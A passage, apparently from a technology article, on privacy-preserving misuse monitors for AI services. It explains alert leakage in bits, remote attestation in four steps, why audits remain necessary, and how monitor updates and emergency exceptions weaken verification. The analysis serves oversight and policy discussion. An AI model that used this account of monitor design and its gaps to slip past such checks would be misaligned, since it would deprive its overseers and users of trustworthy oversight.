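If OpenAI's software sends out only a category and a severity, very little can leak. With 20 categories and five levels of severity, an alert has 100 possible values, so it carries less than seven bits of information. Even so, a "biological weapons" alert from a law firm with one pharmaceutical client could reveal something about that client. The limit also holds only if the software has no other way to send data out, which an outsider has to take on trust or find a way to verify.

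Engineers have a partial solution, called remote attestation. In a monitoring system, it could work like this:

1. The monitoring program runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer that even the machine's operator can't normally look into.
2. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key built into the chip.
3. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version the customer has approved.
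4. If they match, the key service releases the decryption key to that program alone.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes attestation as a way for others to verify the identity and integrity of such an environment. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that these technologies can give stronger and more auditable guarantees than policy alone. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure and so has an interest in the approach, but the talk also lists unsolved challenges, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

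Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. Somebody still has to read the code, and a provider has good reason not to publish a misuse monitor that attackers could study. An independent auditor could inspect it in confidence and publish the fingerprint of the approved version. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since published its white paper, but a document can't prove that the software in use matches it. Gogia also thought the difficulty was verification rather than feasibility.

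An audit doesn't remove the need for trust. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* lists hardware manufacturers, outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems among the things users still have to trust. The monitoring system is the hardest of these to make trustworthy, because it has to examine private text and report on it to someone.

Updates make this harder still. Every change to the monitor changes its fingerprint, so customers or an auditor would have to approve the new version before it could unlock any traffic. A week's review is reasonable for most software, but if the update detects a jailbreak already in use, the provider would have to either go a week without the new check or use an emergency exception. The provider could use the same exception to run code that nobody outside has seen.
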